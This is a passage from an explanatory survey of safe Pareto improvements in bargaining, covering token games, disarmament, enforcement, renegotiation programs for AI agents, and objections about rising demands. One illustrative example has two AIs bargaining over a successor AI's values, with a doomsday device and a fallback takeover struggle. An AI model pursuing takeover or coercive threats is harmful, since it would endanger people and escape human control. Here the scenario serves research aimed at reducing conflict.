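To compare these methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. For each method, they checked whether an SPI existed and calculated how much the best one would add to the players' combined payoff, assuming that all outcomes left after removing dominated actions were equally likely.

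| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain across all games |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| The same, with side payments | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Giving delegates new instructions | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| The same, with side payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Token game with side payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

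Side payments help token games far more than they help the other methods, but part of this benefit comes from modest improvements. Where an SPI exists, the average gain is about 0.33 with side payments and 0.51 without. In 33% of all games, the payments help only one of the players. The results were similar when the payoffs were drawn from a bell curve.

The percentages are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of how many real conflicts have an SPI, because the payoffs in a random game are unrelated to each other. In real threats, one outcome is terrible for the target and bad for the threatener, and the players usually have some idea of what they could do instead. The experiment also left out the scheme with an outside investor, which the theory suggests would work in almost every game.

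### Promises not to use certain actions

Parties can also make conflict less destructive by giving up some of their options, which game theorists call disarmament. Suppose each driver in Chicken can bring a truck or a small car. If both bring trucks, the payoffs are the usual ones, and a crash gives each driver −9. If both bring cars, the payoffs are the milder ones of the token game, and a crash gives each driver −2. If one brings a truck and the other a car, the truck's driver gets 6 and the car's driver gets −10. Both drivers will therefore bring trucks. If both promise to bring cars instead, they play a game with the same structure and better payoffs, so the agreement is an SPI. Each promise has to depend on the other, since a driver who gave up the truck alone would get −10.

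A ban that prevents fighting isn't necessarily safe in this sense. If Aliceland and Bobbesia simply banned armies and defences, each would send its leader to the desert and get a payoff of 1, but a country that would have won the armed standoff would have got 2.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* proves that deciding whether a game has any safe disarmament is NP-complete, even with only two players and only one of them disarming. Two players with 10 actions each have about a million combinations of actions they could keep, and with 20 each they have about a trillion. Checking each combination requires working out which of the remaining actions are dominated and whether what is left matches the original dispute with better payoffs. The proof shows that this search can be as hard as finding a copy of one game inside another.

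Checking a single proposed ban is easier. It is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than problems solvable in polynomial time but easier than NP-complete ones. If the parties limit how many actions they might ban, finding a ban becomes no harder than checking one. Token games with randomised outcomes are easier still, since a computer can find one in polynomial time whenever one exists. The parties can build a token game with whatever payoffs they need, whereas with a ban they are limited to the options they already have.

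The same paper considers parties that can prove what they would have done by default. For example, a player might be known to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming report. If all the players can do this, they can agree to replace each outcome with a better one, and an SPI exists whenever any outcome they might reach could be better for someone without hurting anyone else. This would solve ordinary Chicken, because the players could replace the crash and leave the other outcomes unchanged. AI systems that can read each other's programs might nearly meet this requirement. But they would have to choose their default strategies as if there were no replacement. Otherwise, they would have a reason to choose more aggressive ones.

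### Who enforces the agreement

Others can check after the fact whether the parties kept most of these promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* suggests that courts could enforce them through contracts, or that a party could lose its reputation by breaking them, and argues that almost any kind of outside enforcement needs promises that people can check. To help with checking, each party can use cryptography to publish a locked version of its token move, which it can later open but not change, and the parties can settle any random draw with public random numbers. The court then only has to compare what the parties did with what the token game required.

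Deposits can deter a party from cheating alone. In the version of Chicken where Player 2 can concede, Player 1 receives 8 and then owes up to 5. Player 1 will pay if a third party holds a deposit of more than 5 from it and will keep that deposit if Player 1 doesn't pay. After a clash, a random draw may require both players to crash. A player who expects the other to crash could gain 10 by swerving, so this deposit has to be larger than 10.

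Deposits don't help if both parties want to cancel. Once both have written "dare", each would prefer that Player 2 concede and that they split the 8 equally. Courts normally let the parties to a contract release each other, and neither would sue. But if the players expect to cancel, a clash is worth 4 to each of them and daring becomes the better choice in every case. A player who would have won with 5 then gets only 4, so the agreement is no longer safe. Someone else therefore has to insist on the penalty. An escrow agent could have orders to ignore any joint request to cancel. The outside investor wouldn't need such orders because it is owed 24 and would want to collect.

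Reputation can enforce an agreement in place of a court, but only if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. The Mafia families had no realistic way to sue over a rigged draw, but a family that ignored the result would presumably have been excluded from later draws.

Powell thinks the real obstacle to replacing war with a lottery is that no one can enforce the result. He compares such a lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. In the dispute over the territory worth 100, if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result, but fighting is still worth 56. B would likewise gain 24 by fighting if it lost. Unless someone is strong enough to prevent it, the loser will go to war after the draw.

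When the parties can divide what they want, they may not need an enforcer. Any division that gives A between 56 and 76 of the territory's value leaves neither side with a reason to attack, and it can last as long as the balance of power does. Lotteries and simulated wars are riskier because they may leave the loser with much less than it could get by fighting.

Two AI systems more powerful than any government would have to enforce the result of the contest themselves. Before the contest, they might give control of the disputed resource to a new agent whose instructions both can audit. That agent would have to be strong enough to stop the loser from taking the resource, and both systems would have to trust it not to keep the resource for itself.

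## Fallback deals after incompatible demands

The parties to a substitute contest have to agree on it before they clash, but two AI systems that can read each other's programs might not need a joint agreement. Each could write into its own program what it would accept if their demands were incompatible, and a fallback deal would take effect whenever the two programs matched.

### Programs that read each other

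Researchers study this idea with program games, in which players simultaneously submit computer programs to play a game such as Chicken for them. Each program reads the other's code and then outputs an action, so each program is a commitment that can depend on the other side's commitment.

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. A program called CliqueBot cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. It does as well as constant defection against a program that always cooperates or always defects, and it gets 2 instead of 1 against a copy of itself. A player can therefore submit CliqueBot without a prior agreement, and does no worse than by always defecting if the other player submits something else.

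Readable programs don't prevent every clash, however. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe two AI assistants that are arranging a meeting for their principals. The principals meet only if the assistants choose the same slot:

| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
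| **First chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this Scheduling Game, the first assistant might expect the second to submit a program that gives way to the exact code "always slot 1" but chooses slot 2 against anything else. Such a program would be sensible because it avoids a clash with a firm commitment and takes advantage of weaker ones. If the first assistant puts the chance of this above one in three, it expects more than 1 from submitting "always slot 1", compared with at most 1 from always choosing slot 2. If the second assistant reasons the same way about slot 2, both make firm commitments and the principals never meet.

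Most earlier research on program games was about which equilibria they make possible. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé instead assume only that each player does what is best given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program adds a fallback to whatever program the agent would otherwise have used. In plain words, it works like this:

```
1  Read the other agent's program.
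2  If it is also a renegotiation program:
3      Work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
4      If both agents name the same improvement on that outcome:
5          Do your part of the improvement.
6      Otherwise, do what your original program would have done.
7  Otherwise, run your original program against theirs.
```

Line 2 checks only that the other program has this structure, so the two programs can contain quite different demands, unlike two copies of CliqueBot. Line 3 checks whether those demands clash. If they don't clash and the outcome is already efficient, no improvement exists and the fallback changes nothing. An improvement in line 4 must leave neither agent worse off than under the original outcome. Lines 6 and 7 return the agents to their original programs if the fallback fails.

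The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two parties, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A demands that the successor give 50% weight to A's values. B demands 80% for its own and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. With renegotiation programs, A and B make the same demands, but both also name the same improvement on that outcome, in which each attempts a takeover without using a doomsday device. They could instead have named a simulated war.

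Suppose each AI assigns a value of 100 to a successor with only that AI's values, 0 to a successor with none of them, and −100 to the doomsday outcome. If each has an even chance of winning a takeover struggle that ruins 40% of what they are fighting over, the struggle is worth 30 to each. Falling back to the struggle therefore leaves each AI 130 better off than the doomsday outcome would. However, splitting the successor's values equally would have given each of them 50, and the struggle might still hurt many others.

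The fallback doesn't reward B for demanding more, unlike a clause that makes A back down when their commitments clash. If B insists on 80%, it gets a struggle worth 30, when it could have had 50 by accepting A's terms. This comparison assumes that both AIs would have made the same demands without the fallback, a condition called participation independence.

A would never do worse by using a renegotiation program, provided B doesn't punish it for doing so. If B doesn't use one, A runs its original program. If B uses one but names a different improvement, both act on their original programs. If B names the same improvement, both do at least as well as they would have otherwise. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove this for program games in general. They also assume that an agent will choose to renegotiate if it expects to do equally well either way.

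### When the agents want different fallbacks

Line 4 can fail even if both AIs want to avoid disaster. Suppose A names an equal split as its improvement and B names the takeover struggle. Both AIs prefer either outcome to the doomsday device, but their proposals don't match, so the device goes off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem. It can also arise when two parties want to replace a war over territory with a lottery. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that one party might accept only a lottery that matches its odds of winning the war, while the other insists on even odds.

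Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their 350,000 random two-player games to estimate how difficult this choice is for different kinds of SPI. They treated the choice as a bargaining problem in which players who can't agree play the original game. Among the games where both players could gain, they measured how often the players preferred different SPIs. For the games where the players did, they calculated how much of its largest possible gain each player would get under the other's favourite SPI and under the Nash bargaining solution.

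| Method | Favourites differ when both can gain | Share of largest gain under the other's favourite | Share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 35% | 14% | 67% |
| The same, with side payments | 53% | 10% | 55% |
| Giving delegates new instructions | 3% | 46% | 82% |
| The same, with side payments | 61% | 7% | 54% |
| Token game | 39% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 39% | 14% | 68% |
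| Token game with side payments | 63% | 9% | 62% |

Side payments make SPIs more common but harder to agree on, because they allow each player's favourite SPI to give that player nearly all of the gain. New instructions for delegates cause the least disagreement, perhaps partly because they leave so few SPIs to choose from.

Real disagreements could be worse, because the estimates assume that the players know how much each SPI is worth to the other. An SPI's value to a player depends on how that player expects the original game to go, and players may misstate their expectations.

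### The Pareto meet minimum

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solve the selection problem by proposing a minimum that both agents could secure without agreeing on a particular SPI. Each agent's minimum is its lowest payoff among all the efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for one agent without hurting the other. This pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each assistant's lowest payoff among these is 1, which the first gets from slot 2 and the second from slot 1. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), which slot 3 happens to give. If their demands clash, both assistants get 0.

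The same calculation gives very different amounts of protection in other conflicts:

| Conflict | Payoffs if demands clash | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | −9, −9 | 1, 1 |
| The doomsday device | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Alice's ads against Bob | −$100, −$400 | $0, −$300 |
| The same, but with harm that costs Bob $1 million | −$100, −$1,000,000 | $0, −$300 |
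| Two AIs that each demand 60 out of 100 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The minimum is most valuable when conflict is much worse than surrender. With it, Bob would lose no more than he would by leaving the market, however bad the threat. But the minimum adds nothing when two AIs each demand 60 out of 100, because each gets 10 from fighting and the worst efficient division would give it 0. The minimum also doesn't rule out harmful outcomes. In Chicken, the drivers could get average payoffs of (1, 1) by crashing one time in six and both swerving the rest of the time.

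Under the rule from the 2013 discussion of fairness, agents who wanted 60 and 50 out of 100 got 50 and 40. This rule looks more generous because it takes each agent's minimum over only the two divisions that the agents think fair. If every division of the 100 counts, each agent's minimum is 0.

The economist Matthew Rabin had already shown that players are guaranteed this minimum if they can talk before the game and know each other's strategies exactly. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wanted a guarantee for agents who might be wrong about each other's strategies, as in a commitment race.

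### Why agents need conditional sets of outcomes

The assistants could get (1, 1) if both named it as their fallback. But an assistant that hopes for more may name something else, and then both get nothing. Each program should therefore name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

Suppose the first assistant accepts any outcome that gives the second at most 1, as well as slot 1, the first assistant's favourite. The second accepts any outcome that gives the first at most 1. The best outcome that both accept is then (1, 1). If the second also accepts slot 1, they choose slot 1 and the first gets 3. The first assistant can therefore try for slot 1 without losing the fallback of (1, 1).

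DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that the agents have no reason to fight over the shared rule, because an agent that dislikes a rule can change which outcomes it accepts. For example, if the rule tends to favour Alice, Bob can stop accepting the outcomes that she would otherwise get. The agents still have to settle on one rule, but this is more a problem of coordination, like choosing a common programming language, than a conflict over who gets more.

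A fixed set can cause a different problem. Suppose the first assistant takes a hard line and accepts only outcomes that give the second at most 0.5. (The assistants can produce fractional payoffs by choosing at random.) Consider two possible counterparts:

- One lets the first assistant have at most 1. They settle on (1, 0.5). If the first assistant added (1, 1) to its set, the counterpart would gain and it would lose nothing.
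- Another lets it have up to 1.5. They settle on (1.5, 0.5). If the first assistant added (1, 1), the shared rule might pick that instead, and it would lose 0.5.

The first assistant therefore wants to add (1, 1) against one counterpart but not the other, so its set has to depend on the counterpart's program. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's procedure first works out what the two programs would otherwise agree on. If that would give the other agent less than its Pareto meet minimum, each agent then adds outcomes that raise the other's payoff to that minimum. These outcomes can't reduce the payoff of the agent adding them or leave that agent below its own minimum.

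Against the more generous counterpart, the first assistant adds outcomes from (1.5, 1) to (3, 1), and the counterpart adds outcomes from (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 2.5). The only outcome both add is (1.5, 1), so the counterpart gains 0.5 and the first assistant loses nothing. If they would otherwise have clashed and got (0, 0), the only outcome both add is (1, 1).

### Why offer this much and no more

An agent can't lose by adding these outcomes if the counterpart doesn't respond by accepting less. If the counterpart rejects all of them, nothing changes. If it accepts some and there was previously no agreement, neither agent does worse than in the original clash. If there was already an agreement, the new outcome is at least as good for both, provided that adding improvements never makes the shared rule produce a worse outcome for either agent.

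Offering more could backfire. Suppose the first assistant also accepted an even lottery between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each. The second assistant, which might have accepted slot 1 for a payoff of 1, could now refuse it and get 2 from the lottery, leaving the first with 2 instead of 3. If the first offers the second no more than 1, the second gains nothing by refusing slot 1 and falling back to (1, 1).

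The argument shows only that an agent does no worse by making the offer. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore assume again that agents include additional outcomes when doing so leaves them no worse off. A spiteful agent might refuse to include them. In the move from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1), the first assistant gains nothing, so even slight spite would be a reason to refuse. Refusing a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would take much more spite, since the first assistant would also give up a gain of 1.

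Agents may end up with more than the Pareto meet minimum, but the procedure can't guarantee it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, for any fixed number of rounds, repeated renegotiation can leave the agents barely above this minimum, even if every round improves the outcome for both. This can happen when each agent expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round and therefore offers only tiny improvements itself.

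### What the guarantee assumes

Each agent must be able to read the other's program and know for certain what it will do and what it would have done against a different program. Otherwise, A can't tell whether B would have demanded 80% without the fallback. The programs must also finish running, which isn't guaranteed when each has to predict the other.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé suggest that something similar might work in two more familiar settings. Countries could pass climate laws that bind them only if other countries pass matching laws, and contracts that run automatically on a blockchain could depend on one another. It is less clear how one large AI model could check what another would do in hypothetical situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study whether a surrogate goal would be easier to verify, since counterparts might need to check only that the AI has the goal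 and that its principal has fully delegated the bargaining to it.

The guarantee also assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, so that neither can influence the other's choice of program or treat its own choice as important evidence about what the other will choose. An agent that moved first might reveal how much it feared a conflict, for example, by offering a fallback. In unpublished work, the Center found that the main argument still seems to hold when agents don't commit simultaneously, but it hasn't yet checked this precisely.

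Each agent must also know how much every outcome is worth to the other. Suppose Bob convinces Alice that leaving the market would cost him only $200, when it would really cost him $300. She might then accept a fallback that costs him $200, and he would rather refuse her demand and take the fallback than leave. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the result could be extended to agents with private information, using commitments that reveal this information only under certain conditions.

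The assumption about punishment is harder to defend. An agent must believe that offering a fallback won't change how a counterpart that never renegotiates treats it, and won't make a counterpart that does renegotiate less accommodating. The Center originally called the assumptions about beliefs "mild" in its summary of the result, since punishing someone for a harmless offer seems pointless. *Update for readers*, a July 2026 revision of the summary, calls them "arguably strong".

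One reason for doubt is that agents may avoid studying each other in detail, for fear of being exploited. They might base their demands on something simple, such as whether the other agent uses SPIs at all. If an agent thinks that agents that use SPIs are more likely to give way, it may demand more from them and refuse to renegotiate.

### Finnveden's objection

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found that the published procedure offers the Pareto meet minimum to any counterpart that uses the same general kind of renegotiation program, however little that counterpart is willing to accept. A counterpart therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder.

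The Scheduling Game shows how this could happen. Suppose the first assistant accepts slot 1, and the second thinks there is a 10% chance that the first would also accept slot 2. If both assistants accept both slots, the shared rule picks slot 1. The second assistant has to decide whether to accept slot 1 or hold out for slot 2 without knowing whether the first would accept slot 2.

| What the first assistant offers | Second accepts slot 1 | Second holds out for slot 2 |
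|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 1 | 0.3 |
| An unconditional fallback of (1, 1) | 1 | 1.2 |
| A fallback only if the second hasn't become less accommodating because of it | 1 | 0.3 |

The numbers are the second assistant's expected payoffs. Without a fallback, the second assistant accepts slot 1 and the first assistant gets 3. With an unconditional fallback, the second assistant holds out for slot 2, because it gets 1 even if it fails to get it. The first assistant then gets 1, which is 2 less than if it had not offered the fallback.

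The proof is valid for agents that believe nobody will punish the offer, but the objection shows that agents may have good reason not to believe this. Counterparts can profit from responding badly to the offer, so even those that aren't vindictive may do so.

Under the proposed repair, an agent adds the extra fallback outcomes only if its counterpart doesn't respond by accepting less. In the example, the second assistant would lose the fallback by holding out, so it would go back to accepting slot 1. The Center considers this promising but has not confirmed that it works formally. *Update for readers* sketches the repair, but its writer is "not very confident" in it and hopes to publish a corrected version of the paper.

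Even if the repair works, it will rely heavily on the agents' ability to read each other's programs. The first assistant has to tell whether the second is refusing slot 1 because of the offer or would have refused it anyway. If it wrongly concludes that the offer caused the refusal, it withdraws the fallback, and both assistants get nothing.

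## Whether cheaper conflict leads to more threats

Finnveden's objection concerns one procedure, but a similar worry applies to any measure that makes conflict less destructive. People with theft insurance may be less careful about locking their cars, which economists call moral hazard. Similarly, an agent that expects a failed negotiation to end in burnt money or a simulated war has less reason to avoid failure. It might demand more, make threats it wouldn't otherwise have risked, or refuse demands it would have met.

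The guarantee behind a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) doesn't rule this out, because it takes the parties' original strategies as given.

### How demands could respond to the cost of conflict

A made-up model illustrates how much depends on this. An agent demands a share *d* of some resource, and the other side refuses with probability *d*, so larger demands fail more often. If the other side accepts, the agent gets *d*. If it refuses, the conflict costs the agent *c*, measured as a share of the resource. The agent's average payoff is

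*d*(1 − *d*) − *dc*,

which is highest when *d* = (1 − *c*)/2. Its expected loss from conflict is then *c*(1 − *c*)/2.

| Cost of conflict | Best demand (also the chance of conflict) | Expected conflict loss | Loss if the demand stays at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Cutting the cost of conflict from 0.9 to 0.5 almost triples the expected loss. Cutting it to 0.1 only returns the loss to its original level, because conflict is then nine times as common. If the agent had kept demanding 0.05, cutting the cost to 0.1 would have removed eight-ninths of the loss.

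The other side fares worse, assuming that conflict harms it as much as it harms the agent and counting its concessions as losses. It expects to lose about 0.09 when the harm from conflict is 0.9. When the harm is 0.1, it expects to lose about 0.05 if the demand stays the same and 0.29 if the demand rises to 0.45. It therefore has good reason to want some assurance about demands before it agrees to make conflict less harmful. The agent has a strong incentive to raise its demand, since when the harm is 0.1 it averages 0.20 by demanding 0.45 and only 0.04 by demanding 0.05.

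The model is too simple to predict anything. It assumes that the other side's refusals don't depend on the cost of conflict, and that the agent knows exactly how likely they are. It also implies that nobody makes any demand when conflict costs more than the whole resource is worth, so the most destructive conflicts would never happen. That is hard to accept, because commitment races and mistaken beliefs could still lead to them.

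Suppose there is an extra 1% chance of a clash whatever the agent demands. If a clash does the agent harm equal to 10 times the resource's value, the agent demands nothing, but its expected loss from clashes is still 0.1 times that value. Reducing the harm to 0.1 times the resource's value lowers the expected loss to 0.046, even though the agent now demands 0.45 of the resource. But reducing the harm only to 0.5 raises the expected loss to 0.13. On these assumptions, making clashes less harmful can be worthwhile even if demands rise, provided that the original harm is very large compared with what the parties are fighting over and the reduction is large.

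### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage their counterparts to demand more. The Center has two candidates for how agents would make this requirement precise, but the question is still open.

An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not join.

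In DiGiovanni's formal version, an SPI transforms each agent's original program. Both standards require that the transformation not change the program's demands. Participation independence also requires that the agent would have picked the same original program if the others had used their untransformed programs, while foreknowledge independence requires that it would have done so if it had *believed* the others would use them. He calls these working definitions and isn't sure he will keep them.

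An agent can meet the first standard but violate the second. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't join.

For example, suppose A and B are dividing 100. B always accepts a demand for 50 but refuses a demand for 60 a quarter of the time. A real conflict leaves each of them with 10, and the milder conflict under the SPI leaves each with 40. A must set its demand before it knows whether B has joined the SPI. Demanding 60 gets A 55 on average if B has joined and 47.5 if it hasn't, while demanding 50 gets A 50 either way. A therefore demands 60 if it thinks the chance that B has joined is more than one in three.

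| | A demands | Chance of a clash | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SPI is available | 50 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| An SPI is available and B joins | 60 | 25% | 55 | 40 |
| An SPI is available and B stays out | 60 | 25% | 47.5 | 32.5 |

A makes the same demand in the last two rows, so it satisfies participation independence. It violates foreknowledge independence because it would have demanded 50 if it had known that B would stay out.

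The reason to require participation independence is that if A satisfies it, B can't weaken its own bargaining position by joining. Here, B gets 40 instead of 32.5. In the setting of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, agents satisfy participation independence automatically, because they choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program keeps its original demands. Assuming also that nobody punishes an offer to renegotiate, each agent therefore prefers to join.

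But B would have been better off still, with 50, if nobody had come up with the SPI. If B doesn't take part, A's higher demand leads to a real conflict a quarter of the time, when otherwise there would have been none. This is the best reason to want foreknowledge independence as well. Developers who give their AI an SPI can't be sure that other AIs will use one. If their AI makes the same demands as it would without the SPI, they at least haven't made conflict with non-users more likely.

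The Center finds the exact argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though it reports that some researchers consider the standard important. The standard may also be harder to meet than participation independence, which an agent can satisfy just by not reacting to its counterpart's choice. Foreknowledge independence depends on what the agent expected when it set its demands, and possibly on what its developers expected when they trained it. It comes partly from threatener-neutrality, which Baumann found hard to combine with deflecting threats when the parties are uncertain about each other.

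### Kovarik's objection

Vojta Kovarik, whom the Center cites on foreknowledge independence, argues that SPIs need a demanding assumption to work fully as intended. He imagines several people who have sent delegates to bargain for them and can no longer change the delegates' instructions. A fairy nobody had heard of then offers them a magical contract that will replace the worst outcomes with better ones. They should all sign, since it is too late for anyone to exploit the contract by bargaining harder.

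In reality, people would know about the fairy long before the dispute. They could choose different delegates, or give the same delegates different instructions. Kovarik therefore thinks that, outside the dispute, everyone has to act as if SPIs didn't exist.

He expects violations to be very hard to detect. Someone could tell an AI to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace. Or they could gradually come to favour AIs that bargain hard, perhaps without noticing that they do so because conflict has become less harmful. Tougher AIs could even spread without anyone changing their mind, if the companies that have them make more money.

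Foreknowledge independence might not rule out all of this if agents apply it to one dispute at a time. Suppose a company trains its AI to bargain hard because 95% of the AIs it deals with use SPIs. The company would have trained the AI the same way even if it had known that one particular counterpart wouldn't use one. The AI's demand on that counterpart therefore meets the standard, even though it is higher than it would have been in a world without SPIs.

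Kovarik illustrates the objection with bandits who ambush a merchant's caravan. By default, the bandits carry weapons and the caravan hands over some of its goods. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. The merchant decides beforehand whether to tell the caravan to give in or resist. The caravan's payoff comes first:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
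|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whichever instruction the merchant has given, both sides do better if the bandits come unarmed. But once the merchant expects them to be unarmed, the best instruction is to resist. The bandits still prefer to come unarmed, since they get −1 instead of −2, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where they get 4 less than they did before the SPI.

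If the bandits could earn 1 by farming, they would give up robbery, and few people would mind. But the other party might be someone the merchant needs, such as an investor who wants to build a bridge on the caravan's route. In Kovarik's version of that case, the investor pulls out and gets 1, and the merchant stops trading and gets 0. Originally, each would have got 3.

With the same payoffs, an SPI could cause real violence. Before the SPI, the caravans gave in and nobody fought. Now suppose only some bandits come unarmed, and the caravans have to keep their promise to treat all bandits alike. Resisting becomes the better instruction once more than half the bandits are unarmed. If 80% are unarmed, every caravan resists, and the 20% of ambushes by armed bandits end in a real fight.

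Kovarik stresses that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. If the bandits can visibly commit first, they will insist on coming armed, because that forces the caravan to give in and earns them 3 instead of −1. The SPI then neither helps nor harms. If the same parties meet repeatedly, they can do better. The bandits can come unarmed as long as the caravans give in, and go back to carrying weapons if the caravans start to resist. Both sides then get 4 each time.

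### Replies to Kovarik

Oesterheld answered that he and Conitzer were aware of the assumption, and that people could sometimes satisfy it fairly easily. Suppose two companies send lawyers to settle a dispute. They agree to pay the lawyers as if a harmless clash did as much damage as a real one, and to pay them nothing else. A company may beg its lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying.

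A client could still get round this by hiring a more aggressive lawyer. Oesterheld doubted that clients could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is. Kovarik suspected that people are better at judging this than they realise, though he conceded that the pressure to select tough negotiators might be weak in a one-off dispute. The comparison with lawyers is less reassuring for AI systems, because a developer could run many versions of a model through thousands of practice negotiations and keep the one that wins most.

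Another reader suggested a stronger promise, in which the caravan would work out what it should do if all bandits were armed and then do exactly that even when they are not. Bandits should put down their weapons only in return for this promise, since the weaker promise to treat both cases alike leaves the caravan free to resist in both. Kovarik agreed that the stronger promise would solve the problem but didn't see how people could make it. A world in which all bandits were armed might have had such a different history that nobody could say what the caravan would have done there. He thought the promise would be more realistic for a very powerful AI.

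The same reader pointed out that honest caravans might not lose out to tougher ones. A caravan known for keeping the stronger promise would meet unarmed bandits, while its tougher rivals would face weapons. This works only if the bandits can tell the two kinds of caravan apart. Kovarik's argument that tougher policies would spread assumes that bandits can't tell whether a caravan has become more stubborn than it would have been without SPIs. He thought this assumption was realistic, at least while people are involved.

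Neither side of this exchange showed whether demands would usually rise or stay the same. Kovarik thought that SPIs would sometimes help, and that they might turn out to be a new description of things people already do, such as shouting at each other instead of fighting. He also suggested partial remedies, such as compensating the party that loses out or having agents commit not to change their policies for a fixed period.

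### Why an agent might stay out

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda distinguishes two ways in which joining an SPI could expose an agent to harder bargaining. (A separate risk is that the parties insist on incompatible SPIs.)

The first danger is that the counterpart also joins and then demands more because a clash will be milder. An agent that can check for this can protect itself by joining only on the condition that the counterpart doesn't raise its demands.

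The second danger comes from a counterpart that doesn't take part in the SPI but demands more from agents that use SPIs because it expects them to give in. Attaching conditions to the SPI doesn't help, because this counterpart doesn't want anything from it. The proof that agents prefer renegotiation programs excludes this danger by assumption.

In the example with A and B, the SPI is worth 7.5 to A when both join, because it reduces A's loss from a clash by 30 and they clash a quarter of the time. Suppose that agents that don't join respond to A's joining by taking an extra 10 from A. Joining is then worthwhile for A only if more than 57% of the agents it deals with also join. The first agents to consider an SPI could all decline for this reason, even if they would all be better off once most of them had joined.

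A threatener may have a reason of its own to stay out. In the earlier warehouse example, Alice demanded $30,000 and Bob's agent refused 40% of the time. With a surrogate goal in place, Bob might be tempted to have his agent refuse 70% of the time:

| Expected result per threat | Agent refuses 40% | Agent refuses 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss if Alice threatens to burn money | $18,000 | $9,000 |
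| Bob's loss if Alice threatens sabotage | $58,000 | $79,000 |
| Alice's gain from threatening to burn money | $14,000 | $2,000 |
| Alice's gain from threatening sabotage | $13,600 | $1,300 |

If Bob is confident that Alice will threaten only her own money, the tougher policy halves his loss. Alice can keep him from adopting it by publicly committing to ignore the surrogate goal. The tougher policy would then cost Bob $21,000 more per threat than the old one, so he keeps the refusal rate at 40% and she gets $13,600. She would get $400 more by using the surrogate goal if Bob kept that rate, but if she doesn't trust him to do so, it is worth giving up the $400 to keep him cautious. Bob's warehouse is then in as much danger as before.

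Agents that deal with many others might also turn down an SPI to influence later negotiations. Kovarik mentions that an agent could refuse an SPI that would benefit it, hoping its counterpart will conclude that it has to make a better offer next time.

### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

A surrogate goal gives the agent no reason to bargain more boldly, but this helps only if the agent itself decides how boldly to bargain.

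In the simple model, the frequency of conflict can depend heavily on who sets the demand. Suppose a surrogate goal cuts the principal's loss from a conflict from 0.9 to 0.1, while the agent still counts it as 0.9. If the agent sets the demand, it asks for 0.05, and the principal's expected loss from conflict is 0.005. If the principal sets the demand first, knowing that the agent will soon have the goal, the best demand is 0.45 and the expected loss is 0.045. Conflict is nine times as likely in the second case, even though the surrogate goal is the same.

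This is why Oesterheld's decision factorization puts the surrogate goal before any other commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that surrogate goals arguably work only in that order. The order matters even more if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence. A principal that locks in a demand for 0.45 can satisfy participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded 0.05 without the surrogate goal.

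Order also matters in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, where the players must sell their security to the outside investor before making other commitments. If one driver in Chicken first showed the investor a commitment to always dare, without the other driver finding out, the price would rise from 2/3 to 4. The committed driver would lose nothing in the game itself, because daring and swerving are equally good against an opponent who dares one time in six. With half of the higher price, its total would rise from 3 to about 4.7, while the other driver's would fall from 3 to about 1.3.

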